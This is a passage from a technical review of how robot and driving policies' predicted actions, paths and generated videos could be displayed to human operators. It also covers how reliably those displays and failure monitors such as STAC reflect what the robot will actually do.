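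It is also the least informative source, because no number in it refers to an object. For example, the storeroom gripper might be 60 centimetres from the shelf and moving towards it at 20 centimetres per second, with the can and the carton 10 centimetres apart. Straight paths to the two objects would be only 3.3 centimetres apart at the end of a one-second chunk, and 1.7 centimetres apart at the end of the half that the robot executes. The drawn line would stop 40 centimetres short of both objects, and would reach one only in the last second before contact.

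The gripper command helps a little, since an upcoming "close" shows that the arm is about to grasp something. But even a line that ends on the carton is ambiguous, because the arm may be about to take the carton or push it aside to reach the can.

### When the next chunk takes another option

A task can often be done well in several ways, and a policy trained on human demonstrations learns more than one of them. In Diffusion Policy's standard example, a simulated gripper has to push a T-shaped block and can go around it from the left or the right. The policy learned both routes and chose each about equally often.

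Within a run, Diffusion Policy kept to one side, while an older method called BET switched between them. Predicting actions in chunks helps because all the actions in a chunk belong to the same route. But the next chunk starts from new noise, which can lead to the other route. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm whose current chunk passes above an obstacle while the new one passes below it. Both chunks can be valid continuations of the same past, according to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), but a robot that switches between them at the boundary makes a sudden jump.

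The line above the obstacle accurately showed the operator the command, but not how the robot would move over the next second. Sometimes the line should change. When researchers shifted the real T-shaped block by hand, Diffusion Policy immediately and correctly began pushing it from the opposite side. On a screen, that justified change would look much the same as one caused by noise.

One remedy is to sample many chunks from the same images and draw them all. If the storeroom policy might reach for either object, the operator would see one bundle of lines bending toward the can and another toward the carton, where a single line would show only one of them. The spread of the lines alone is a poor sign of failure. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested the variance of a policy's sampled actions as a failure signal. It worked badly where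 the task allowed several routes, because successful runs had widely spread samples too.

### What the controller and the object do to the command

There is usually more software between the policy and the motors. In the Diffusion Policy experiments with the T-shaped block, a controller interpolated the policy's ten commands per second to 125, capped the gripper's speed at 0.43 metres per second, and kept it above the table. For another set of tasks, a controller running about a thousand times a second kept the two arms from hitting each other or the table. If the policy commands a movement through the table, the ghost will show that movement even though the arm won't make it. A programmer can fix most of this mismatch by applying the same limits to the chunk before drawing it.

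Contact is harder, because robots often press on things by aiming past them. ACT's arms carry out each command with a controller that pushes harder the further the joint is from its target. ACT is therefore trained on the positions of the small arms that the human demonstrator held, instead of the positions that the robot arms reached, since the gap between the two sets the force. To grip a soup can, such a policy commands the fingers to close further than the can allows. A ghost hand drawn from those commands would have its fingers inside the can. A display could use the overlap as a rough indication of how hard the robot will squeeze, but an operator who took the ghost hand for the predicted position would be misled.

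The chunk also doesn't show how the object will respond. In one of ACT's tasks, one arm pushes a battery into a remote control while the other holds the remote in place against the force of the spring in the slot. The remote could slip even if both arms received exactly the commands drawn.

### Measuring whether successive chunks agree

The robot discards the tail of each chunk, so the next chunk covers some of the same moments, and a monitor can compare the two. Agia and colleagues built a failure detector, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), on this idea. If a chunk has *h* actions and the robot executes *k* of them, the old and new chunks overlap for *h* − *k* steps, which would be 25 steps with π0.5's default settings.

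STAC doesn't compare the two chunks directly, since they may differ only because of the noise. Each time the robot replans, the policy samples a whole batch of chunks, and STAC measures a statistical distance *D* between the old batch and the new one over the steps they share. It then adds up the distances as the run goes on:

η = *D*(batch 0, batch 1) + *D*(batch 1, batch 2) + … up to the present.

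An alarm goes off when η passes a threshold, which Agia and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. They used 50 such runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. For new runs that resemble these, the method keeps the false alarm rate at or below about 5%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that we can expect a link with failure because a policy predicting several steps ahead must implicitly predict how the scene will change. In familiar situations that prediction should be accurate, so the next chunk should change little of the previous one.

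In a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box, STAC classified 96% of runs correctly, including runs with box sizes that were not in the policy's training data. In a version of the T-block task, it was the only method to exceed 90% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. That is encouraging, but 20 runs of one task are too few to support a firm conclusion.

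STAC is weak in the situation where the storeroom operator needs help. It caught only 44% of failures in which the policy went wrong steadily, for instance by stalling or drifting off course. An arm that moves smoothly and consistently to the carton will produce chunks that agree perfectly. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task was progressing, which raised detection to 93%. In their timing, that model (GPT-4o) took 14 seconds on average to answer, far too long to stop a reach.

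An operator also cannot tell from STAC's score whether the line on the screen will stay where it is. If a policy has an even chance of going left or right at two successive moments, its distribution has not changed, so STAC would treat it as consistent even as the drawn line flips from one side to the other. A display would need a second check on the chunks the robot actually uses. That check would be prone to false alarms if used to detect failures. When Agia and colleagues tried a simpler distance that did not compare distributions, it flagged 73% of the successful runs with unfamiliar boxes.

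Results on a general-purpose VLA are weaker. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) ran STAC as a baseline on OpenVLA, which succeeded in 51% of its runs on a set of simulated household tasks. On tasks the detectors had already seen, STAC's balanced accuracy was 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple comparison of the model's internal states with those from earlier runs reached 0.76. Park and colleagues' own detector also reads hidden states. They count resampling among the approaches too slow for real-time use, while Agia and colleagues call STAC's overhead negligible. The disagreement probably comes from the size of the models. Agia and colleagues sampled from policies trained for one task each. On π0.5, Black and colleagues found that a method drawing 16 candidate chunks took 2.3 times as long as their own, which draws one.

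### Making successive chunks agree

Black and colleagues instead made each new chunk fit the old one. Their method, real-time chunking, computes the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. This computation takes *d* steps, during which the robot is certain to carry out the next *d* actions of the old chunk. The method freezes those actions and generates the rest of the new chunk around them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. After the frozen part, it also pulls the new actions toward the old ones, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over the remaining overlap. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes the effect as encouraging "partial agreement" between chunks.

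A display could fade the line at the same rate as these weights, so that its brightness shows how strongly the old chunk still constrains the next one. On Black and colleagues' robot, *d* was about 6. If the robot starts computing a new chunk after every 25 actions, their formula gives the old chunk full weight for the first 0.12 seconds, about 0.19 at 0.3 seconds, and practically none by half a second.

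The team compared real-time chunking with three alternatives on a real two-armed robot running π0.5, in 480 trials that took 28 hours of robot time. The six tasks included lighting a candle and plugging in a network cable. Real-time chunking completed tasks fastest at every delay, but the advantage was statistically significant only when the researchers added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. At those delays, averaging overlapping chunks, as ACT does, made the arms shake so much that it triggered the robot's protective stop. In the simulated tests, averaging did poorly even with no delay, since the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right may run straight into it.

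If the method pulls each new chunk toward the previous one, the two will match more closely even when the policy's forecast was poor, so disagreement between them becomes a less reliable warning sign. A STAC-style monitor would have to sample extra chunks without the pull. The team measured speed and task progress, not how well the old line forecast the motion. To measure that, researchers would have to record the distance between each discarded tail and the path the arm then took, and report it separately for the seconds before a failure.

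## Predicted paths drawn in the camera image

A line drawn from a one-second action chunk reaches the can or the carton on the storeroom shelf only when the gripper is almost there. Some policies also output a predicted path for the gripper, a line or set of points that often extends to the end of the task. Drawn over the camera image, this path can run through the can and on to the basket while the gripper is still half a metre from the shelf. The path is much coarser than a chunk. It may have only five points, and it usually gives positions in the image, which the motors cannot execute.

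A line on the camera image can also show where the gripper has already been. In *TraceVLA*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) drew the robot's past motion onto the image that the policy receives, and fine-tuned an existing model, OpenVLA, on 150,000 robot trajectories marked this way. They report that the new model outperformed OpenVLA by 10% on a simulated benchmark and by a factor of 3.5 on a real arm. The drawing helps the policy to act, but an operator who saw it without a label could easily mistake it for a forecast.

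### Three ways to connect a path to the motion

A drawn path may influence the motion, have no effect on it, or be the motion command itself. All three look the same on a screen, so a designer has to check how the path connects to the part of the model that produces the action.

In some systems the path is an input to the action generator. *RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023) gives an arm's policy a sketch of the gripper's path as an extra image alongside each camera frame. *HAMSTER* (2025) uses a vision-language model to draw a two-dimensional path and a low-level policy to turn that path into actions. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network that outputs a path and then the action. In all three, editing the path can change the motion, and an intervention test would show by how much.

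In other systems, the path is a side output that the action generator never receives, like the imagined narrator's sentences, so editing it changes only the picture on the screen. One network can produce both kinds of path. Lee and colleagues also trained MolmoAct on examples where the correct output was a path with no action after it. If an engineer requested such a path for the screen and obtained the action in a separate call, the displayed path would not influence the arm. A path generated after the action also has no influence on that action, like the sentences in one version of Wulff and colleagues' model.

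The path can also be the action itself, which a conventional controller follows as in a modular stack. Driving models that output waypoints work this way, as do arm policies that send their paths to an inverse-kinematics planner, which calculates the joint angles for each gripper position. Editing the path then changes the motion directly, within the limits of what the controller can track.

### From image to path to action in MolmoAct

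MolmoAct, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, takes a camera image and an instruction and generates three strings of tokens in a fixed order.

The first string is a rough map of how far away each part of the scene is. It has 100 tokens, each one of 128 possible codes. Lee and colleagues made the training targets by compressing maps from a separate depth-estimation model into these codes.

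The path comes next and has one to five points. Each point is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 255 that give its position across and down the image. The first point is the gripper's current position, and the others mark where it should be at even intervals from now until the end of the task.

The network then generates the action as tokens, each of which selects one of 256 bins. A single-arm movement takes seven tokens: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. After fine-tuning for a particular robot, the network outputs eight such movements at a time.

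If *I* is the image, *T* the instruction, *d* the depth string, τ the path and *a* the action, the whole procedure is

p(*d*, τ, *a* | *I*, *T*) = p(*d* | *I*, *T*) × p(τ | *I*, *T*, *d*) × p(*a* | *I*, *T*, *d*, τ).

In the last factor, the action can depend on the path, but also directly on the image and the instruction. Foutter and colleagues described the same side route in driving models with reasoning text. MolmoAct succeeded in 86.6% of runs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, against 85.5% for the next best model in the comparison, but that result does not show which route it uses.

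MolmoAct's training paths came from recordings of human-controlled robots. Lee and colleagues asked a vision-language model to point to the gripper in every frame, then connected the points. The path MolmoAct predicts is therefore a forecast of where a demonstrator's gripper would have gone. No step checks whether the robot can reach the path or would collide with anything along it.

Because the points are evenly spaced, the line also shows an operator where the task will end more clearly than which object the arm will pick up on the way. Demonstrations in the team's own dataset last 112 steps on average. At the start of a run that long, the five points fall at steps 0, 28, 56, 84 and 112. Suppose the arm grasps the can at step 40. The second point shows the gripper still on its way and the third shows it already carrying the can, so the straight line between them may miss the can and cross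 the carton. At step 16, when the spacing has shrunk to 24 steps, the second point would land on the grasp, but after that it would fall beyond it.

### When someone edits the path

Lee and colleagues tested whether a person could redirect a real arm by drawing a line. They placed a clean bowl and a dirty bowl on a table and gave an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl". Once the model had predicted a path to one bowl, a user tried to redirect it to the other, either by sketching five points on the camera image or by rewording the instruction. For comparison, they also reworded instructions for π0-FAST, another VLA. Each method had 15 trials, scored 0.5 for heading to the intended bowl, 0.85 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it.

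| Steering method | Headed to the intended bowl | Grasped it | Lifted it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, drawn line | 14 of 15 | 9 | 7 | 0.75 |
| MolmoAct, reworded instruction | 9 of 15 | 4 | 2 | 0.41 |
| π0-FAST, reworded instruction | 4 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Lee and colleagues call the 0.75 a success rate, although the arm lifted the right bowl in fewer than half of the trials. The direction of travel matters more for a transparency display, and the arm went toward the bowl at the end of the line in all but one trial.

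However, a person's line reaches the network differently from MolmoAct's own path. The interface draws the line onto the camera image, and the network goes straight from that image to the action without generating its depth and path tokens. Lee and colleagues trained it for this on 10.5 million separate examples, as many as for its normal mode. They acknowledge that this steering does not use the model's own spatial reasoning and does not work for more complicated tasks. An intervention test on the displayed path would instead overwrite the path tokens the network had generated and check whether the action changed.

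The bowl test also did not put the path in conflict with the instruction, which fitted either bowl. An operator most needs to know what happens when the two conflict, for example when the instruction names the can but the predicted path ends on the carton. If the action generator gives more weight to the instruction, the arm will take the can and the display will have raised a false alarm. A researcher could measure this by editing paths to contradict a clear instruction.

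RT-Trajectory avoids the conflict because Gu and colleagues removed the language instruction. Its policy receives a short history of camera images and a sketch, so the sketch is its only information about the task apart from the scene. They trained it on about 73,000 demonstrations of kitchen tasks and tested it on seven skills absent from that data, including folding a towel and turning a swivel chair. With hand-drawn sketches, it succeeded in 50% of 64 trials, or 67% when the sketch also showed height. A policy trained on the same data with language instructions succeeded in 16.7%, a larger language-instructed model in 11.1%, and a policy given a picture of the finished task in 26%. These figures measure success at the task, not how closely the arm followed the sketch, but the policy could hardly have done so well without using the sketch. Gu and colleagues also report that changing the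 sketch changed the policy's behaviour in a reproducible way, but they give examples, not a count.

The sketch is also closer to a commitment than MolmoAct's path is. A person or a planning program draws it once, on the first image, and the policy receives the same sketch at every step of the run. MolmoAct generates a new path each time it computes a new chunk of actions, so its line can move from one object to the other between chunks. The sketch cannot switch objects this way, but it will still point to the old spot if someone moves the can.

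### How closely the arm follows the line

Gu and colleagues compared two of the three connections on the same paths. In one condition, their learned policy took the path as input, and in the other, an inverse-kinematics planner executed it directly.

| Source of the path | Task | Planner executes the path | Policy receives the path (flat sketch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a person's hand | Pick up an object | 42% | 94% |
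| Video of a person's hand | Fold a towel | 25% | 75% |
| Code written by a language model | Pick up an object | 83% | 89% |
| Code written by a language model | Open a drawer | 71% | 60% |

The paths from videos were wobbly, and the planner reproduced their errors. The learned policy could adjust its motion to the scene, for instance to the way an object was lying, and it did much better than the planner. The planner did better on the drawer, where the path was straight and precise. But an arm that corrects a bad path must depart from the line drawn on the screen.

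Designers face a trade-off. If the path is the action, the display is accurate, but the robot will follow even a bad path. Using the path only as an input allows the robot to recover from errors but makes the display approximate, so the gripper may leave the gap beside the soup carton even if the drawn line passes through it. Gu and colleagues describe their policy as making its best effort to follow the sketch, and suggest that users may want to mark regions where it must do so strictly, such as near fragile objects.

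Researchers could use the discrete Fréchet distance to measure how far the gripper's actual path deviates from the displayed one. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other if neither ever turned back. Gu and colleagues used it to find the training motions most similar in shape to each new one. A display designer could use the measured deviation to decide how wide to draw the line.

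Asking people to judge the drawing doesn't answer this question. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, ten participants wrote 87 instructions for 30 images from the internet, and people voted on which model drew the best path for each. MolmoAct beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and *HAMSTER* in more than 1,000 votes. No robot moved, so the votes show that MolmoAct's paths are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense but don't test whether they are faithful.

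### What a flat line leaves out

A line drawn in a camera image does not show depth. A simple camera places an object at the horizontal position *u* = *fX*/*Z* in the image, where *X* is the object's distance to the side of the camera's axis, *Z* is its distance in front of the camera, and *f* depends on the lens. A can 20 centimetres to the side and one metre in front has *u* = 0.2*f*, and so does a carton 25 centimetres to the side and 1.25 metres in front. If they also appear at the same height in the image, a path that ends at that spot could lead to either, although they are about 25 centimetres apart.

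The loss of depth affects the robot as well as the operator. When MolmoAct follows a hand-drawn line, it often keeps to the line within the plane of the image but moves imprecisely toward or away from the camera. Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own depth tokens to lift the line into three dimensions, but leave this for later work. RT-Trajectory also performed better with height information. With a flat sketch, its policy had trouble working out how high to reach when picking something up from a chair.

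Gu and colleagues also add some of the missing information to the drawing. They vary the line's green value with the gripper's height and its red value with progress through the task, which shows the direction of travel. The red value gives only a fraction of the total time, though, so a two-second reach and a twenty-second one would look the same. Circles mark where the gripper closes on an object and where it lets go. For the storeroom operator, a circle on the can would be more useful than a more precise line, because it distinguishes the object the arm will grasp from the ones it only passes.

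*HAMSTER* notes that a two-dimensional path cannot convey force or rotation. The same line would describe an arm that lifts a soft carton gently and one that crushes it. Zhong and colleagues make a similar point about orientation and conclude that paths made only of positions are poorly suited to complex work with dexterous hands. They also consider paths less useful when the robot can see only part of the scene, because it cannot plan a complete route in advance.

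MolmoAct's path gets worse when something hides the gripper from the front camera, which can happen just as the arm reaches into a shelf. RT-Trajectory assumes that neither the camera nor the robot's base moves during a task. On a mobile robot, the program would have to redraw the line for every new viewpoint.

### The time a path takes to generate

A path is useful only if the robot can generate it quickly enough. MolmoAct generates its depth and path tokens one after another before it generates the action. *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, argues that this kind of reasoning makes policies too slow for closed-loop control, in which the robot keeps correcting itself from fresh images. The successor model normally generates continuous actions with no readable step before them. A variant called MolmoAct2-Think still predicts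 depth first, but not a path.

To save time, MolmoAct2-Think divides the image into a 10-by-10 grid and predicts new depth codes only for cells that have changed since the last step. An operator might notice from the resulting depth map that the model has placed the shelf too far away, but the map would not show which object the arm was going for. A display built around MolmoAct's path would lose that path, its most useful element, in an upgrade to MolmoAct2-Think.

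The new design offers a partial measure of how much the depth map influences the motion. Each layer of its action generator has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales how much of the depth information gets through. Fang and colleagues start each gate at about 0.02, and training adjusts it. If the gates stay low, the depth map can have little effect on the motion, and an engineer can check that without running the robot. High gates would show only that the information gets through. Fang and colleagues also replace 10% of the depth codes with random ones during training to make the model more tolerant of its own errors. This probably helps the robot by making the action less sensitive to any single error on the map, but it also weakens the link between the display and the motion.

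### Paths in self-driving cars

A path describes a self-driving car's motion more completely than an arm's, because a car stays on the road surface and its position seen from above leaves little out. Driving models commonly predict waypoints in this bird's-eye view, according to Zhong and colleagues. Depth becomes a problem again only if the display projects the waypoints onto a forward camera image, which requires estimating the road's slope.

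Waypoints at regular time intervals also show the car's planned speed. If the points are half a second and seven metres apart, the planned speed is 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. If the gaps shrink to three metres, the car plans to slow to about 22 km/h. A display that joins the points into a smooth ribbon loses this information, so separate points would be more useful to a passenger who wants to know whether the car will brake for a pedestrian.

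The waypoints may not be the final command. Zhong and colleagues note that vision-language models often output them too infrequently for smooth control, and that one solution is to have a conventional planner refine them into a higher-frequency signal. If that planner can shift the path, for example to avoid a kerb, the display should draw the refined path.

Engineers can also train a driving network to mark nearby vehicles, cyclists and lane lines, which brings back much of what a modular stack would show. The question about connection applies to these marks too. If the planning part receives them as inputs, deleting a cyclist from the list may change the car's path. If they come from a side branch, a box around the cyclist is evidence that the network can detect cyclists, but not that the path takes this one into account. Deleting the box wouldn't affect the path in either case, so a researcher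 should instead remove the cyclist from the camera images and see whether the path moves.

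## Predicted video of what will happen next

A path drawn on the camera image shows where the gripper will go, but not what will happen to the things it touches. The line to the soup can looks the same whether the can ends up in the gripper or on the floor. Some robot policies also predict images, which a display could play as a short video of the arm, the can and the carton moving. Chen and colleagues put predicted outcomes on level 3 of their transparency model, and a video shows them more directly than any other output of a learned policy. Operators also need no training to understand a video. However, a generated video can look just as convincing when it is wrong.

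Researchers call a policy trained to predict future images as well as actions a world action model. The experiments relevant to displays used simulated and real robot arms, not cars.

### Four designs and what they leave to watch

Most world action models start from a video generator, a network trained on web video to continue a scene from an image and a sentence. An encoder compresses the video frames into smaller arrays of numbers, called latents, and the generator works on these. It starts with random latents for the future frames and removes the noise in steps, as a flow-matching policy does with an action chunk. A decoder then turns the clean latents into pictures. The robot can skip the decoder because its action network takes the latents as input, but a display needs it to show the predicted video.

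*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) sorts these policies into four designs by how the prediction connects to the action.

A video-then-action policy generates a video of what will happen next, and a separate network, called an inverse dynamics model, works backward from the changes in the video to the movements that would cause them. If the video shows the gripper moving four centimetres closer to the can, the inverse dynamics model outputs the commands for that movement. The two networks can learn from different data, the video network from ordinary footage and the inverse dynamics model from robot recordings. An error in the video carries over into the motion.

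A video-feature policy runs the video generator only partway and passes its internal activations to the action network. This saves a lot of computing time but produces no picture to display. The activations are also hard to interpret, so an engineer may be unable to tell whether the policy uses information about the future or only features that happen to correlate with the task.

A joint policy denoises the video and the action together, so the partly denoised video can influence the partly denoised action, and often vice versa. A training-only policy learns to predict video because this improves its internal representation of the scene, but it runs on the robot with video prediction switched off.

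| Design | Predicted at run time | What a display could show |
|---|---|---|
| Video-then-action | Video, then action | The video from which the policy computed the action |
| Video-feature | Internal numbers, then action | Nothing a person can read |
| Joint | Video and action together | The video generated beside the action |
| Training-only | Action | Nothing, unless the display runs the video part separately |

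### How the instruction reaches the arm

The two designs that leave a video to watch correspond to two ways of writing the same probability. Let *o* be the camera images so far, *q* the robot's joint readings, *G* the instruction, *o*′ the future images and *a* the action chunk. A joint policy models

p(*o*′, *a* | *o*, *q*, *G*)

in one piece. A video-then-action policy splits it into a video prediction and an inverse dynamics step:

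p(*o*′, *a* | *o*, *q*, *G*) = p(*o*′ | *o*, *q*, *G*) × p(*a* | *o*, *o*′, *q*).

Any joint distribution can be split in two, but the last factor would normally still contain *G*. The formula above leaves it out. If engineers build the policy that way, the word "can" affects the arm only through the predicted video. When the video shows the gripper closing on the carton, the instruction cannot separately send the arm to the can. MolmoAct's predicted path does not guarantee this, because its action step also receives the instruction directly.

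A designer would have to check whether a particular policy is built this way. In *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the formula for the action step of such models still includes the instruction. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula without the instruction to describe DreamZero, NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter model. But DreamZero is a single network trained to produce the video and the action at once, and the formula doesn't by itself stop the instruction from reaching the action inside that network. Even if the instruction is kept out, the action step receives the current images, so a policy that has always found the can on the left could still reach left whatever the video shows.

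### Agreement with the action and agreement with the outcome

A predicted video can mislead an operator by showing a different movement from the one the robot is about to make. For example, the video might show the gripper closing on the can while the commands move the gripper to the carton. The video can also show the right movement but the wrong result, as when it shows the can going into the basket, but the can slips out after the gripper closes on it.

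*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two problems. It describes agreement between a video and the action generated with it as an internal property of the prediction, and treats the match between the video and what then happens as a separate source of uncertainty. Its examples of the second problem come from running Cosmos 3 Edge, a world action model, on a simulated arm. In one run, the video showed a banana staying next to the gripper, but in the simulator the arm pushed it away. In another, a yogurt moved a good distance in the video but hardly at all when the robot acted.

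A program can measure agreement with the action before the arm moves. Ahmed and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on recordings of robots, with no input from the policy. It takes the predicted video and works out what commands would have produced it, and the program compares these with the commands the policy actually generated. If *L* is the average difference, in standard deviations of the training data, then

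agreement = ½ exp(−*L*) + ½ (share of steps on which the two gripper commands match).

If the commands differ by half a standard deviation on average and the gripper commands match on 28 of 32 steps, the score is ½ × 0.61 + ½ × 0.875, or about 0.74.

The team used this score for test-time scaling, in which the policy generates several candidates at each decision and a program picks one to execute. Their program, WISE, adds the agreement score to a score for the action's smoothness and validity and a score for the task progress visible in the last predicted frame. With four candidates, Cosmos 3 Edge succeeded in 12 of 50 runs instead of three. When the program used only the agreement score, the policy succeeded in eight. The team cautions that a gap of a few points between selection methods could be due to chance at this sample size.

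Ahmed and colleagues suspected that a candidate whose video and action disagree is also the most likely to depart from its video once the arm moves. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they counted successes, not how often the motion departed from the video. The score would also do little to catch a video of the wrong object in the storeroom. The commands for reaching the can and the carton are nearly the same for most of the way, so the error would lower the score only slightly.

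### How often the predicted scene matches the real one

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measured agreement with the outcome, which they call action-state consistency. In simulation, they ran Cosmos-Policy, the joint model from *Cosmos Policy* (2026), on 24 one-arm kitchen tasks. They also ran LingBot-VA, a video-then-action model, on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of about 50 two-arm tasks.

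At a given moment the policy outputs a chunk of actions and a prediction *ô* of the scene at the end of it. The robot executes the chunk, and the researchers encode the real camera image at that point, *o*, into the same kind of latents. The consistency score is

*c* = exp(−α *d*(*o*, *ô*)),

where *d* is the mean squared difference between the two sets of latents and α is 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 1. A difference of 1 gives 0.90, and a difference of 5 gives 0.61. Comparing latents instead of pixels makes the score less sensitive to small visual variations. The value of α is arbitrary, and Ruan and colleagues use the score only to rank runs. A display that printed 0.90 as "90% reliable" would be giving the operator a probability that nobody had measured.

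Scores differ a lot from task to task, so the researchers rescaled each run's average score against other runs of the same task. Successful runs tended to score higher than failed ones, with a gap of 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell success from failure by the score alone. Its AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA.

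These AUCs cover only the tasks on which successful runs had the higher average score. Ruan and colleagues say so, but this selection makes the result look better than it would be in practice, because an engineer setting up a display for a new task would not know which group the task belonged to. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the gaps of 0.76 and 0.99 over all tasks correspond to lower AUCs, roughly 0.70 and 0.76. Rescaling the score also requires earlier runs, and the classifier used averages over whole runs, so it sorted runs only after they had ended.

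A score that falls when the robot fails is useful to an automatic monitor, but it is a problem for a person watching the video, because the video is less accurate in the runs that fail. In one example from the study, the model predicted a closed door when the door was open, and the robot got stuck. In others it predicted a grasp that did not happen, a clear route for an arm that hit an obstruction, or a mug handle lined up with a rack when it wasn't. An operator watching those videos would have seen the task going well. The invented storeroom display that was usually wrong during failures had the same weakness, which seems to occur in real systems too.

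The likely cause is again that the model was trained mostly on successful demonstrations. One remedy is to add recordings of the policy's own runs to the training data. *Cosmos Policy* gives an example in which the model predicted the resulting state more accurately after training on such recordings.

### A stuck arm with an accurate forecast

On some tasks the pattern disappeared or reversed. Failed attempts to turn on a tap scored higher than successful ones, and failures at pressing a coffee machine's button scored about as well as successes or better. Ruan and colleagues found that the arm had often stalled in these runs. The predicted scene became almost still and matched the real scene, which was still too. They call this background collapse. Sometimes the policy had stopped producing useful movements partway through, as if the task were complete. In other cases the object had left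 the camera's view and was in a position that the training data hardly covered.

One check of this explanation measured how much the real scene changed over each chunk, using the same distance between latents. Consistency was lower when the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA. In the failed runs of the tasks that broke the pattern, the amount of change dropped steeply as the run went on. So the score partly measures how little is happening. An arm lifting a can over a carton gets a lower score than an idle arm for a prediction of the same quality.

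Suppose the storeroom gripper has jammed against the edge of the shelf. The camera image and the predicted video are both still, and an indicator next to them shows that recent predictions have matched the camera almost perfectly. An operator who looks after several robots might glance at this screen and turn to another robot. The display is correct about the next second, but the predicted video looks the same whether the arm has finished, is waiting or is stuck. The reliability score is also at its highest when the arm is stuck, which is when the operator most needs to intervene.

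STAC, the monitor that compares successive action chunks, has much the same weakness. A stuck arm repeats the same actions, so any check that counts repetition as a good sign will pass it.

Weather forecasters have a standard answer to this problem, which is to compare a forecast with the trivial one that tomorrow will be like today. A display could do the same by reporting

1 − *d*(real, predicted) ÷ *d*(real, current scene).

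If the scene has changed by 4 units and the prediction missed by 1, the result is 0.75. A prediction no better than a frozen picture gets 0. When nothing has moved, the formula divides by zero or by a tiny number, so the program should show "no movement" instead of a score. That message would have helped in the storeroom, but in tasks that need little movement, such as pressing a button and waiting for the coffee, an alarm for stillness would go off during normal work. A display would therefore also need some estimate of whether the task is finished, such as the progress output that *LM-X* describes.

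Ruan and colleagues tried to keep the arm from stalling. Their program generates eight candidate futures at each decision, averages them, and executes the actions of the candidate closest to the average. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 67.3% in the kitchen tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on RoboTwin 2.0. These gains amount to about eight of roughly 1,200 runs per method in the kitchen and about 14 of roughly 500 on RoboTwin, so either could be chance. The collapse still occurred in some cases, and they think that removing it would probably take changes to training, such as more recordings of a robot retrying after a failure.

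A display could show how much the eight candidates agree, since this is known before the arm moves. But all eight are samples from one model. If the policy usually picks the carton, most of the videos will show it picking the carton, and the program will tend to select one of those.

### Whether the arm uses the video

Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero's generated video and the robot's motion matched closely, even when the behaviour was poor. They attribute most of its failures to errors in the video, which the policy then carried out. DreamZero often fell short in their tests, which placed two-armed robots in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. It completed 62.2% of the work on familiar kinds of task, against 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model in the comparison. On kinds of task absent from its training, such as untying shoelaces, it completed 39.5% against 16.3%.

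If the claim holds, a display of the predicted video could warn the operator of errors that start in the video. Before the arm took the carton, the policy would generate a video of it doing so. In Ruan and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the video showed a successful grasp and the arm failed. Both can be true, because choosing the wrong object is a mistake in the plan, while a slipping grasp is a mistake about physics. The video could well reveal mistakes of the first kind and hide the others. Ye and colleagues describe a general pattern and do not count cases, so it is hard to judge how the failures divide between the two kinds.

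A close match between the video and the motion also doesn't show that the video causes the motion, since DreamZero denoises both together from the same images. The match isn't always close, either. When Ahmed and colleagues ran a smaller version of DreamZero on the LIBERO benchmark, removing the score for agreement between video and action changed which candidate WISE picked in 30% of decisions. Errors in their inverse dynamics model may account for some of these changes.

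Yuan and colleagues tested whether a robot needs to predict video at run time. They built four versions of one model on the same video generator. Fast-WAM, the training-only version, learns to predict video during training but goes straight from the current image to the action at run time. The second version denoises video and action jointly, and the third generates the video before the action. The fourth has Fast-WAM's structure but does not predict video in training. The table gives success rates in simulation, with a separate column for putting a can in a basket, as in the storeroom.

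| Version | RoboTwin 2.0, average | LIBERO, average | Can into basket, varied scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (video in training only) | 91.8% | 97.6% | 69% |
| Joint | 90.6% | 98.5% | 23% |
| Video-then-action | 91.3% | 98.0% | 28% |
| No video at all | 83.8% | 93.5% | 72% |

On average, generating the video at run time made almost no difference, while leaving video out of training lowered the RoboTwin score by eight points. On a real robot folding towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. The effect of generating the video varied widely between tasks. It clearly hurt performance when the robot had to put a can in a basket, but it helped with a task involving a can and a pot, where the two versions that generate video succeeded 99% and 100% of the time and Fast-WAM, which does not, succeeded 88% of the time.

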